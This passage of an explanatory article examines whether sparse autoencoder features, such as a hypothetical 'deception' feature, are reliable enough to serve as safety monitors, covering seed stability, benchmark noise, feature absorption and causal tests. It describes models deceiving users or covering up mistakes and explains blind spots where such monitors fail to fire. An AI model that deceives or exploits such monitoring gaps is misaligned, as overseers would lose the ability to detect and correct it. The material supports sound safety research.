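| Encoder norm | Length of the feature's encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature fires (logarithm) | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | Offset that shifts the feature's response | 0.545 | 0.865 |

To combine them, Lim and colleagues used logistic regression. They standardised each statistic by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives six values z₁ to z₆ for every feature. The classifier turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

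$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_6 z_6)}}$$

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that stable features score high and unstable ones low. Five-fold cross-validation tests the classifier on features it has not seen by fitting it on four fifths of the features and scoring the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth has been scored.

With all six statistics, the AUROC was 0.869. When Lim and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure 1,000 times, the average fell to 0.500, the level expected by chance. Activation frequency, which Song and colleagues had linked to consistency, had an AUROC of only 0.610 on its own and added nothing to the other five statistics.

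Several of the statistics carry overlapping information. Reconstruction contribution alone predicts almost as well as crowding alone, yet removing it from the full classifier lowers the score by only 0.002. Mean activation is only the third-best single predictor, but removing it lowers the score the most. The full classifier did about as well at k = 128 as at k = 64 (0.863). At k = 256 it reached only 0.708, in a dictionary where 79% of the features did not meet the firing cut-off.

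Labels based on only two comparison runs are noisy, so Lim and colleagues trained five fresh SAEs for 500 million tokens and compared each feature with four partners. Crowding alone then reached 0.857, up from 0.812 when the labels came from only three of the five SAEs. Cleaner labels would explain the rise, but the stricter labels probably also leave out more of the difficult cases, because a feature compared with four partners has more chances to match in some runs and miss in others.

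### Why crowded features come back

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, because no other feature can replace it. In a crowded region, they thought an SAE could rotate its features slightly without losing much.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that crowded regions hold concepts important enough for every run to represent them with several features, whereas isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights. The second, which would make the result less impressive, is that a feature in a crowded region may find a match simply because some direction is always nearby, since both the predictor and the label come from cosine similarities between decoder directions.

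The hypothetical model that stores the time of day in a plane shows how this could happen. Suppose the SAE has 24 features for the plane instead of three. With one seed, it learns the full hours, and with another, it learns 0:20, 1:20, 2:20 and so on. Each feature then has a counterpart 5 degrees away in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. All 24 features are crowded and count as stable, although the model represents full hours no differently from other times.

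In the first of two controls, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary in all 512 dimensions. This preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary. No feature then had a match at 0.7, so they labelled the features with the highest remaining similarities "stable", using the same number of stable features as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

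The random rotation rules out the possibility that crowded features match better regardless of where the other dictionary's features lie. It doesn't rule out the time-of-day case, because it would also move the second dictionary's 24 features out of the shared plane, which would destroy their matches along with the genuine ones.

The second control does address that case. For each stable feature, Lim and colleagues correlated its activations on the test tokens with those of its match in another dictionary. The median correlation was 0.90. It was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and a random feature of similar frequency. If each time-of-day feature fired within half an hour of its own time, the noon feature would share 40 of its 60 minutes with the 12:20 feature and the other 20 with the 11:20 feature. Features in the real dictionaries were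 not split between two matches in this way. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). When the label also required a correlation of at least 0.5 with both matches, the classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.872.

This makes the second explanation unlikely as the main one, though it doesn't establish the first. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) provides some indirect support. Borobia and colleagues measured leverage, which is low for a feature if any linear readout of it unavoidably picks up a lot of interference from the others. In all 40 published weight matrices they examined, 24 of them SAE decoders, leverage was spread less evenly than in a random matrix of the same shape. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model, it was spread almost as evenly as in random matrices. So the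 uneven geometry of a dictionary seems to reflect what the language model has learned. However, the study did not compare seeds, and leverage is not the same as crowding.

A feature that comes back and fires on the same tokens may still have a different effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, ablated a feature, then separately ablated its match from another seed. Li counted the two effects as the same if the squared difference between them was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs met this threshold, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

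The usual matching threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is far too lenient to show that two features do the same job. If two features fire on the same tokens but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the squared difference between what they add to the activations is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 times the squared size of the first feature's contribution, which is twice Li's limit. Li applied the limit to the model's final output, but applying it at the SAE's own layer predicted the outcome correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs in every setting on the first set of test images. Lim and colleagues' classifier predicts matches at 0.7, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't show whether the returning feature does the same job.

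### Moving the classifier to another model

The labels for fitting the classifier come from retraining SAEs, so the classifier saves work only if it carries over to dictionaries without labels. It carried over almost perfectly between seeds of the same SAE, scoring within 0.0013 of a classifier fitted to the target's own labels. The table shows the results when Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia-70m and applied it elsewhere. They standardised the statistics with the means and standard deviations of either the source or the target, and using the target's requires no stability labels.

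| Target | Source scaling | Target scaling | Fitted to the target's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 1 billion tokens | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m, 500 million tokens | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 million tokens | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |
| Pythia-70m at 1 billion tokens, fitted at 50 million | 0.697 | 0.630 | 0.869 |

The ranking loses almost no accuracy when transferred within the Pythia family. On GPT-2, with the source model's scaling, it was worse than random. The likely cause is reconstruction contribution, which varies 142 times as much across GPT-2's features as across Pythia-70m's and, without rescaling, outweighs the other five statistics. Rescaling recovers most of the lost accuracy.

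In the last row, a classifier fitted to an early checkpoint of the same SAE did poorly on the finished one, although it had reached 0.937 on the early checkpoint. The rescaling that rescued the transfer to GPT-2 made this transfer worse, so a user who has no stability labels for the target can't tell whether rescaling will help or hurt.

Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, at a layer halfway through models with at most 410 million parameters. Gemma Scope's dictionaries are JumpReLU SAEs on larger models, and it is unknown whether crowding predicts anything for them.

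The classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on decoder directions has a narrower use: it would help people who train one more dictionary on a layer for which somebody else has already trained many. It is also a logistic regression, but it predicts which features are unstable from the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 feature's direction. They report an F1 score of about 0.73 when unstable features are those that never reappeared, and 0.67 when they also include features that reappeared in up to 10% of runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged features that are unstable) and recall (the share of unstable features that are flagged). Flagging every feature would score 0.18 if a tenth of them were unstable. The classifier carries over to other seeds, but it can't accept a direction from a model of a different width.

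### What a score means for one feature

AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks features. A developer who cites a single feature needs to know how likely the classifier's prediction for that feature is to be correct, which also depends on how common stable features are.

This example assumes a cut-off at which the classifier recognises 80% of stable features and 80% of unstable ones. An AUROC of 0.869 allows about this, since the figure would be 79% if both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width. Lim and colleagues report that 76% of the labelled features were stable after 1 billion training tokens, but only 15% after 50 million. For 1,000 labelled features, the verdicts would be as follows.

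| | 76% stable | 15% stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable features judged stable | 608 | 120 |
| Unstable features judged stable | 48 | 170 |
| **"Stable" verdicts that are right** | **93%** | **41%** |
| Unstable features judged unstable | 192 | 680 |
| Stable features judged unstable | 152 | 30 |
| **"Unstable" verdicts that are right** | **56%** | **96%** |

A "stable" verdict from the same classifier is very likely to be right in one dictionary and more likely wrong than right in the other. Even the 93% is a smaller gain than it seems, since 76% of the features in that dictionary are stable anyway. The classifier's raw score doesn't solve the problem, because Lim and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training. A score of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance of being stable only if the two groups are equally large.

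The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5's 88% accuracy at guessing from a feature's description whether it is stable. The test set had equal numbers of stable and unstable features. If only one in six features were unstable and GPT-5 were still 88% accurate on each kind, about four in ten of the features it called unstable would be stable.

Finding the share of stable features requires retraining. Training one more dictionary gives a rough estimate of how many features come back, but it also makes the classifier largely unnecessary. With the 95% and 5% cut-offs of Gerasimov and colleagues, checking whether a feature has a match in the new dictionary separates stable from unstable features with an error of around 5% or less for each group, compared with the 20% assumed for the classifier.

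### Can a benchmark score stand in?

Published dictionaries usually come with quality scores, often from SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs. A good score does not guarantee that the features in a dictionary are reliable. Chanin tested how reliable the scores themselves are.

Six of them are meant to measure overall quality. Sparse probing trains a probe on only a few features, and sae-probes does the same with 113 datasets instead of five. Automatic interpretation has a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions where they fire. RAVEL measures whether editing features changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) ablates features to remove a bias from a probe. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates features to damage one probe without damaging the others.

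Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise. Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and checked whether the SAEs that recovered those directions better also scored higher. This second test could not include automatic interpretation or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model. In a third test, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that every feature kept its encoder but got another feature's direction. This should sharply lower any sound measure of the whole SAE.

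| Score | Noise (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | Rank correlation with recovery of known directions | Falls when the decoder is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 0.48 to 0.87 | No |
| sae-probes | 0.1–0.2% | not tested separately | No |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.5% | not testable | No |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.2% | not testable | Yes |
| SCR | 3–6% | 0.65 with 10 features ablated, −0.64 with 500 | Yes |
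| TPP | 3–39% | −0.03 with 10 features ablated, 0.60 with 500 | Yes |

SCR and TPP did badly. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 features ablated, SCR ranked an artificial SAE that had been given all the right answers below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either metric. The dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built from their most stable features did slightly worse on targeted intervention, but those results came from SCR and TPP, so they are weak evidence that selecting for stability does any harm.

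Sae-probes is the most dependable score, but even with it, small differences between SAEs are hard to detect. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, including some versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best with each seed.

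None of this would be a problem for a developer who only wants to know that a dictionary is reasonably good. But the probing and interpretation scores look only at when features fire, so they can't detect that the decoder directions are wrong. They also start from a high floor. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active features, reached 0.74 on sparse probing, compared with 0.86 for the real one. (Matching decoder directions between seeds would miss a shuffled decoder too, because all the directions are still there. Matching encoders as well, as Paulo and Belrose did, would catch it.)

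There is also direct evidence that an SAE can score well even when its features are not reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs trained on little data shared few features with the reference. Yet probes that used a single feature worked about as well with these SAEs as with those trained on 500 million tokens, and automatic interpretation scores were sometimes higher with less data.

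### Ranking or acceptance

A developer can reasonably use a predictor that takes little compute to choose which features to test first. Suppose a search turns up 200 features whose labels relate to deception, and the developer has time to test 20 of them properly, with new text for each label and interventions on the model. Starting with the crowded features should put more stable ones among the 20. This saves work that has to be done feature by feature, but it doesn't save retraining, because one new dictionary can test whether all 200 features come back.

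Discarding the other 180 would be harder to justify, because nearly half of the "unstable" verdicts in the example were wrong in a well-trained dictionary, and the rarest features might never have received a score. If the developer later claims that the language model itself uses one of the 20 as a unit, they need to find matches for that feature in new dictionaries, because a high crowding score is not enough evidence. If nobody can train new dictionaries, the safety case should describe the feature's stability as untested.

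## Does the feature fire when its concept is present, and only then?

A "deception" feature that reappears in sixty dictionaries may still respond to something else, such as the word "lie". To check the label, researchers have to test the feature on text that wasn't used to write it.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Top-activating passages show that the concept is usually present when the feature fires very strongly. They don't show whether it is present when the feature fires weakly, and weak activations may be the majority. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample and the labeller reads the top 20, the label is based on 0.2% of them. The passages also can't show cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire, since all of them activate the feature.

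Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that most work on SAE features relies on such passages. More rigorous studies have tended to measure only precision, the share of firings that are correct. Recall, also called the firing fraction, is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires. The studies that also measured recall found it lower than expected.

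### A test with near misses

A better check uses three sets of inputs: positives that contain the concept, negatives that are ordinary text without it, and near misses that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. Whoever writes them should do so before looking at what the feature fires on, because someone who already knows that it fires on tax fraud will tend to think of tax fraud when asked for examples of deception.

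If the claim is that a feature can be used to monitor a model for deception, the positive test examples have to be replies in which the model itself deceives its user. Stories about liars, quoted lies and honest mistakes are good near misses to use as negative examples.

Features fire on tokens, but the claim is about whole replies. The simplest way to score a reply is to take its highest activation. Longer replies then cause more false alarms. A feature that wrongly fires on one token in 1,000 would do so at least once in 39% of 500-token replies, if the errors were independent. All sets should therefore contain replies of similar length.

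The table gives invented results for 700 replies at three thresholds.

| Reply | Number | Above 0 | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie to the user | 100 | 92 | 80 | 45 |
| Misleading omission | 100 | 48 | 20 | 3 |
| Ordinary honest reply | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Story about a liar | 100 | 85 | 70 | 40 |
| Quoted lie | 100 | 78 | 55 | 20 |
| Honest mistake | 100 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Firing fraction** | | **70%** | **50%** | **24%** |
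| **False-alarm rate, ordinary replies** | | **3%** | **0%** | **0%** |
| **False-alarm rate, near misses** | | **58%** | **43%** | **20%** |

At a threshold of 2, the feature fires on half of the deceptive replies and none of the 200 honest ones, but it also fires on 70% of the stories about liars, almost as often as on outright lies. A test without these near misses would have hidden the problem. "Talk of lying" would be a better label than "deception". Raising the threshold to 5 reduces the false alarms but doesn't separate lies from stories, and the feature then misses nearly all the misleading omissions.

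The feature raised no false alarms on 200 ordinary replies, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the 95% upper bound. It is best to choose the threshold on half of the inputs and report the rates on the other half, because the rates will look slightly too good on the inputs used to choose the threshold.

### How automatic scores work

Nobody can write such tests by hand for millions of features, so researchers use language models to score the labels. In detection scoring, a model reads the label and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Fuzzing is a variant in which some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the feature is throughout the text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Simulation also tests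 whether the label accounts for how strongly the feature fires, but it takes much more compute.

In the detection test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of its top passages. A second instance then used the description to classify 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that didn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would get 0.5.

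Detection scoring covers weak firing but rarely catches a miss, where the concept is present and the feature doesn't fire. If one passage in 10,000 contains deception, the chance that any of the 50 random passages does is at most about 0.5%. A feature that misses most deception can therefore score as well as one that misses none. Few random passages closely resemble the ones the feature fires on, so a feature that fires only on lies in novels could also get a high score with the label "deception". Detection scoring measures how well the label predicts when the feature fires, so a high score doesn't show that the feature predicts the concept, as a monitor requires.

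### When a more specific feature takes over

Some misses result from how SAEs are trained. Chanin and colleagues examined a Gemma Scope feature that seemed to fire on tokens starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier for such tokens, but it didn't fire on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. They called this problem "feature absorption".

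To see why it happens, suppose a language model represents deception by a direction p, and false claims to have run a test by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. Such claims are always deceptive, so the activation vector for them is p + c. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features that fire on a false test claim | L1 penalty | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
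| Separate | "deception" (p) and "false test claim" (c) | 2λ | 2 |
| Absorbed | "false test claim" (p + c) | √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ | 1 |

Both dictionaries use the "deception" feature for all other deception, with the same sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours the absorbed version, in which the encoder of the "deception" feature has learned not to activate it on false test claims. A monitor that watches only this feature would miss all of these claims. The absorbed version's advantage depends on the specific concept never occurring without the general one, because the combined feature would otherwise add deception to the reconstruction of honest text.

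Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when they made the second occur only with the first, the SAE merged the two into one feature, and the feature for the first direction didn't fire when the second was present. The first direction was present in 25% of the data and the second in 5%, so the feature for the first missed one in five of its cases.

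The language model itself doesn't lose any information through absorption. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does. When the model had to name the first letter, ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Removing the part of the feature along the probe direction eliminated almost all of that effect.

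Feature splitting, in which a general feature divides into several specific ones, is less of a problem than absorption. For example, a Gemma Scope dictionary has one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", and a developer can watch both. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and looks right, and its strongest examples don't show the cases where it fails to fire.

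Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models with L1 or TopK. They counted a case only if a probe detected the first letter, none of the features for that letter fired, and a single other feature aligned with the probe had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This criterion excludes cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature fires weakly, so they consider their rates an underestimate. These rates are for spelling features, and the rate for a concept like deception could be quite different.

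Tuning the SAE doesn't solve the problem. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features, and low precision and high recall in those with many.

Matryoshka SAEs might help more. They train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own. This should make exceptions less likely in the most general features, because the smallest dictionary has no specific features to cover them. Chanin and colleagues also place some hope in training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This can break a feature like "Einstein" into parts such as "German" and "physicist", and it might reveal a deception component inside a narrower feature.

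Neither approach guarantees that a rare concept gets a feature at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some of them thousands of times more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. (The directions occurred independently, so this experiment doesn't measure absorption.)

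A developer who has written examples of deceptive replies can look for absorption by checking which other features fire on the examples that the "deception" feature misses.

### Good labels for random networks

Label scores also need a null baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on three random versions of the same models. For the first version, they replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before any training. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and they scored the labels by fuzzing.

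On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that the random networks did so well because their words still have consistent vectors, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to label correctly.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens in trained and random models. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

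Heap and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average label score can't show whether SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one.

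Even in a random network, a feature labelled "the word 'lie'" may fire on exactly that word. The label is then accurate, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the network has learned nothing. This matters for deception because a feature that fires on "lie", "trick" and "fake" could easily get the label "deception" and a high score. One way to check is to run the same positives and near misses through an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. If that SAE's best feature does as well as the real "deception" feature, vocabulary alone is enough to pass the test.

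### Random parts inside the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model intact and randomizes part of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another does the same with the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. With BatchTopK on Gemma-2 2B, labels for this third version scored almost as high as labels for a fully trained SAE, which scored 0.90.

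That is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder and label scores depend only on when a feature fires. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder also isn't very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with almost any concept, while the best match in a random dictionary of this size would typically be about 0.1. By the paper's calculation, a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any feature, but a feature can be useful without matching a concept exactly.

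However, scores fell only slightly when the constraint was much tighter. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31, accuracy on probing with one feature fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Scores on these tests do seem to depend on something other than well-placed directions.

The paper also addresses the objection that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of features rather than one. It replies that people label and steer single features, and that even five-feature probes do only 3.0–7.9% better on a trained SAE than on the best baseline. The gap can be larger for the random encoder. On the twelfth layer of Gemma-2 2B, five-feature probes reached an accuracy of 0.85 with a trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.73 with a random encoder. Guessing would score 0.5, so accuracy above chance was about a third lower with the random encoder.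 Across all the baselines, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each.

There is also some evidence that label scores are related to more than vocabulary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, features that reappeared in nearly every run got higher detection scores than those that almost never did. A low score is therefore a reason for doubt, and features with high scores are worth testing on the near misses.

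### Labelling safety features at scale

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and automatically labelled 1,758 safety-related features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror.

The search for candidate features used 10,000 pairs of queries. A language model made each pair by rewriting a query to remove the risky concept while keeping everything else as similar as possible. A feature qualified if more than 75% of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it fired on more than 20% of the queries with the concept. The low recall threshold makes sense for a catalogue, because a feature for stabbings shouldn't fire on every query about violence. But a feature that barely meets the recall threshold misses almost 80% of the cases, so its failure to fire is weak evidence that the concept is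 absent. The 75% precision also depends on half of the test queries containing the concept, which would be far from true in ordinary use.

A reasoning model then wrote each label from passages at several levels of activation, not just the strongest examples. To measure confidence in the label, Weng and colleagues used a simplified form of simulation scoring. They split each text into eight segments and had a model predict only whether each segment activates the feature. This required about 55% fewer generated tokens than token-by-token simulation, and the results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.8.

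In this study, labels with a score above 0.2 count as interpretable. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variance in activations, so much of what the feature does may have nothing to do with its label. The score also depends on which model writes the label. 80% of the labels written by DeepSeek-R1 passed, compared with 43% of those written by QwQ-32B. The number of safety features found on one layer fell from 1,160 when the SAE's k was set to 200 to 264 at k = 1,000 and none at k = 2,000.

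Their most informative test is closer to the near-miss test. They asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and recorded three features with labels about adult content and label scores above 0.4. They then repeated the test with 20 invented addresses that looked similar and with 20 ordinary websites. One feature was mostly inactive on both new sets, whereas the other two responded to how an address looks. All three would have passed on their label scores, but only one appears to track what the model has learned about a site.

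In the same test, all three features were barely active for onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on other features or associate the site only weakly with explicit content. Absorption by a feature for that particular site would produce the same result.

Some of the rewritten queries are poor near misses. In one pair on terrorism, the original describes a shooting game called "Terror Attack" in which terrorists have occupied a camp. The rewrite replaces the terrorists with "enemy forces" but keeps the game's title. Neither query involves real terrorism, so the pair can test only whether a feature responds to the mention of terrorists.

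For deception, this limitation would be more serious. Weng and colleagues say their catalogue doesn't cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study with negative results for automatically labelled features as deception detectors. Rewriting a text can remove every mention of lying, but whether a false reply is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the model knew when it wrote it. The test may therefore have to count the same wording as deception in one case and not in another.

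## Does the model's behaviour depend on the feature?

A feature that fires on deceptive replies and on none of the near misses may still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering with the feature (forcing it on) or ablating it (setting it to zero). Steering can show that the feature influences behaviour. Ablation gives better evidence of how the model produces that behaviour, because it removes only what the model was already using.

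Both interventions can also damage the model in general. A model that can barely write a sentence will deceive less, but that says nothing about deception. Researchers therefore compare the change in the target with the average change in everything else they measure:

$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{average fall in the target}}{\text{average absolute change elsewhere}}$$

$$\text{steering specificity} = \frac{\text{average rise in the target}}{\text{average absolute change elsewhere}}$$

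In this invented example, a developer ablates a "deception" feature on prompts that often lead the model to deceive and steers with it on prompts that rarely do.

| Share of replies with | Before and after ablation | Change (points) | Before and after steering | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (the target) | 60% → 20% | 40 | 5% → 35% | 30 |
| A refusal | 10% → 12% | 2 | 10% → 25% | 15 |
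| Hedging | 30% → 25% | 5 | 30% → 50% | 20 |
| A spelling mistake | 4% → 5% | 1 | 4% → 14% | 10 |
| **Average change elsewhere** | | **2.67** | | **15** |
| **Specificity** | | **15** | | **2** |

Ablating the feature changes deception 15 times as much as it changes the other behaviours, while steering with it changes deception only twice as much. A ratio near 1 would mean that the intervention has no particular connection to deception, so a large part of steering's effect is general disruption.

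The ratio depends on which other behaviours the developer measures, and it doesn't show the size of the effect. If ablating the feature reduced deception by 0.4 points and changed other behaviours by an average of 0.01 points, the score would be 40, but the effect would be too small to be of practical use. A score of 0 can mean that the feature fired and had no effect, or that it never fired and there was nothing to ablate. The firing fraction distinguishes these cases.

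The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the result. Templeton and colleagues therefore computed this error first, changed the feature, and then added the error back, so that the changed feature was the only difference from the normal run.

### A test with known answers

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, runs both tests on a toy model whose concepts are fully known. The model compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions. Each concept is absent 95% of the time, and each counts 10% less in the training loss than the one before it. The model dropped the 10 least important concepts and represented the other 22.

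Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on this model's activations and picked a good one (k = 4) and a degraded one (k = 13). In the good SAE, all 22 concepts had a feature whose direction matched theirs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In the degraded SAE, only 11% did, averaged over three seeds. For each concept, Bal ablated the feature with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, on inputs that contained only that concept. To test steering, Bal forced the same feature on when the concept was absent.

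The median ablation specificity was 169 in the good SAE and 0 in the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features did not fire on any of 500 inputs containing their concept, so ablating them changed nothing. In the good SAE, this happened for 2 of the 22.

The abstract misstates this result by saying that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar in the degraded SAE were causally inert. The 77% is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, and most of those pairs can't have passed the bar if the SAE recovered only about 11% of the concepts. The body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a similarity of 0.92. Poor matches can be expected not to fire. The two failures in the good SAE are more worrying, because their similarities were above 0.9999.

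Bal later retrained and retested both SAEs with settings that make the calculation exactly repeatable on the same system. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the medians include a few matches for concepts outside the 22.

| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched features that never fire | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
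| Median ablation specificity | 134 (107–167) | 68 (22–106) |
| Median steering specificity | 38 (33–42) | 17 (14–21) |

All five features that never fired had similarities of at least 0.986. Among the features that did fire, similarity predicted ablation specificity well in the good SAE (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of specificity) and less well in the degraded SAE (0.47).

The exact numbers depend heavily on the training run. The good SAE's median steering specificity was 150 in the first run. The "degraded" SAE recovered 82% of the concepts in the second run, up from 11% in the first. Bal explains that the new procedure converged to different weights, but the three original seeds varied by only about 6 percentage points, so something else may have changed too. Both runs still contained nearly perfect matches that never fired.

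### Two concepts on one line

In the second run, all five of these failures had the same cause, which a small example can show. Suppose a model uses a unit vector d to represent how a reply deals with a mistake. Openly admitting the mistake gives the activation vector 2d, and covering it up gives −2d. No reply does both, so a model that is short of dimensions can keep both concepts on one line. Elhage and colleagues saw such opposite pairs in their toy networks. An SAE learns one feature for this line, with d as both its encoder and its decoder direction.

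| | Admission | Cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 2d | −2d |
| Dot product with d | 2 | −2 |
| Feature's activation after ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| Absolute cosine similarity to the concept | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of ablating the feature | Admission disappears | None |
| Change that produces the concept from a neutral state | Add 2d | Add −2d |

The feature matches both concepts perfectly but activates only when the model admits a mistake, so a developer who monitors it for cover-ups will never detect one. For cover-ups, the feature passes the steering test, because subtracting its direction makes the model cover up its mistakes, but it fails the ablation test, because it is already inactive when the model covers something up.

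In the good SAE, one feature fired on every input with concept 1 and had an ablation specificity of 535 for it. The same feature was also the best match for concept 8. It never fired on concept 8, but forcing it to a negative value produced that concept with a steering specificity of 310. The other four cases had steering specificities between 143 and 261. The sign of the forced value matters in such a test. An early version of Bal's code always pushed in the positive direction, and it measured an effect of exactly zero when checked on a concept that pointed the other way.

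Training a better SAE doesn't remove this problem, because a better SAE learns the shared line more precisely. But the matching rule can exaggerate the problem. Suppose a dictionary contains one feature that points towards cover-ups with a similarity of 0.999, and another that points the opposite way with a similarity of -0.9997. A rule that ignores signs would choose the second. Before concluding that a dictionary can't detect cover-ups, developers should look for the best match with a positive sign.

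### Seven matches in GPT-2

Bal also tested one layer of GPT-2 with a published SAE and 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Bal estimated each concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on eight prompts without the concept from the average on eight prompts with it. The threshold for a match was only 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and the feature matched to one of them never fired.

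One of the seven features failed, a rate of 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 58%, so failures could be rare or could be the majority. The median ablation specificity of the seven was 1.6, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so it isn't clear that ablating a typical feature affected its own concept more than the others.

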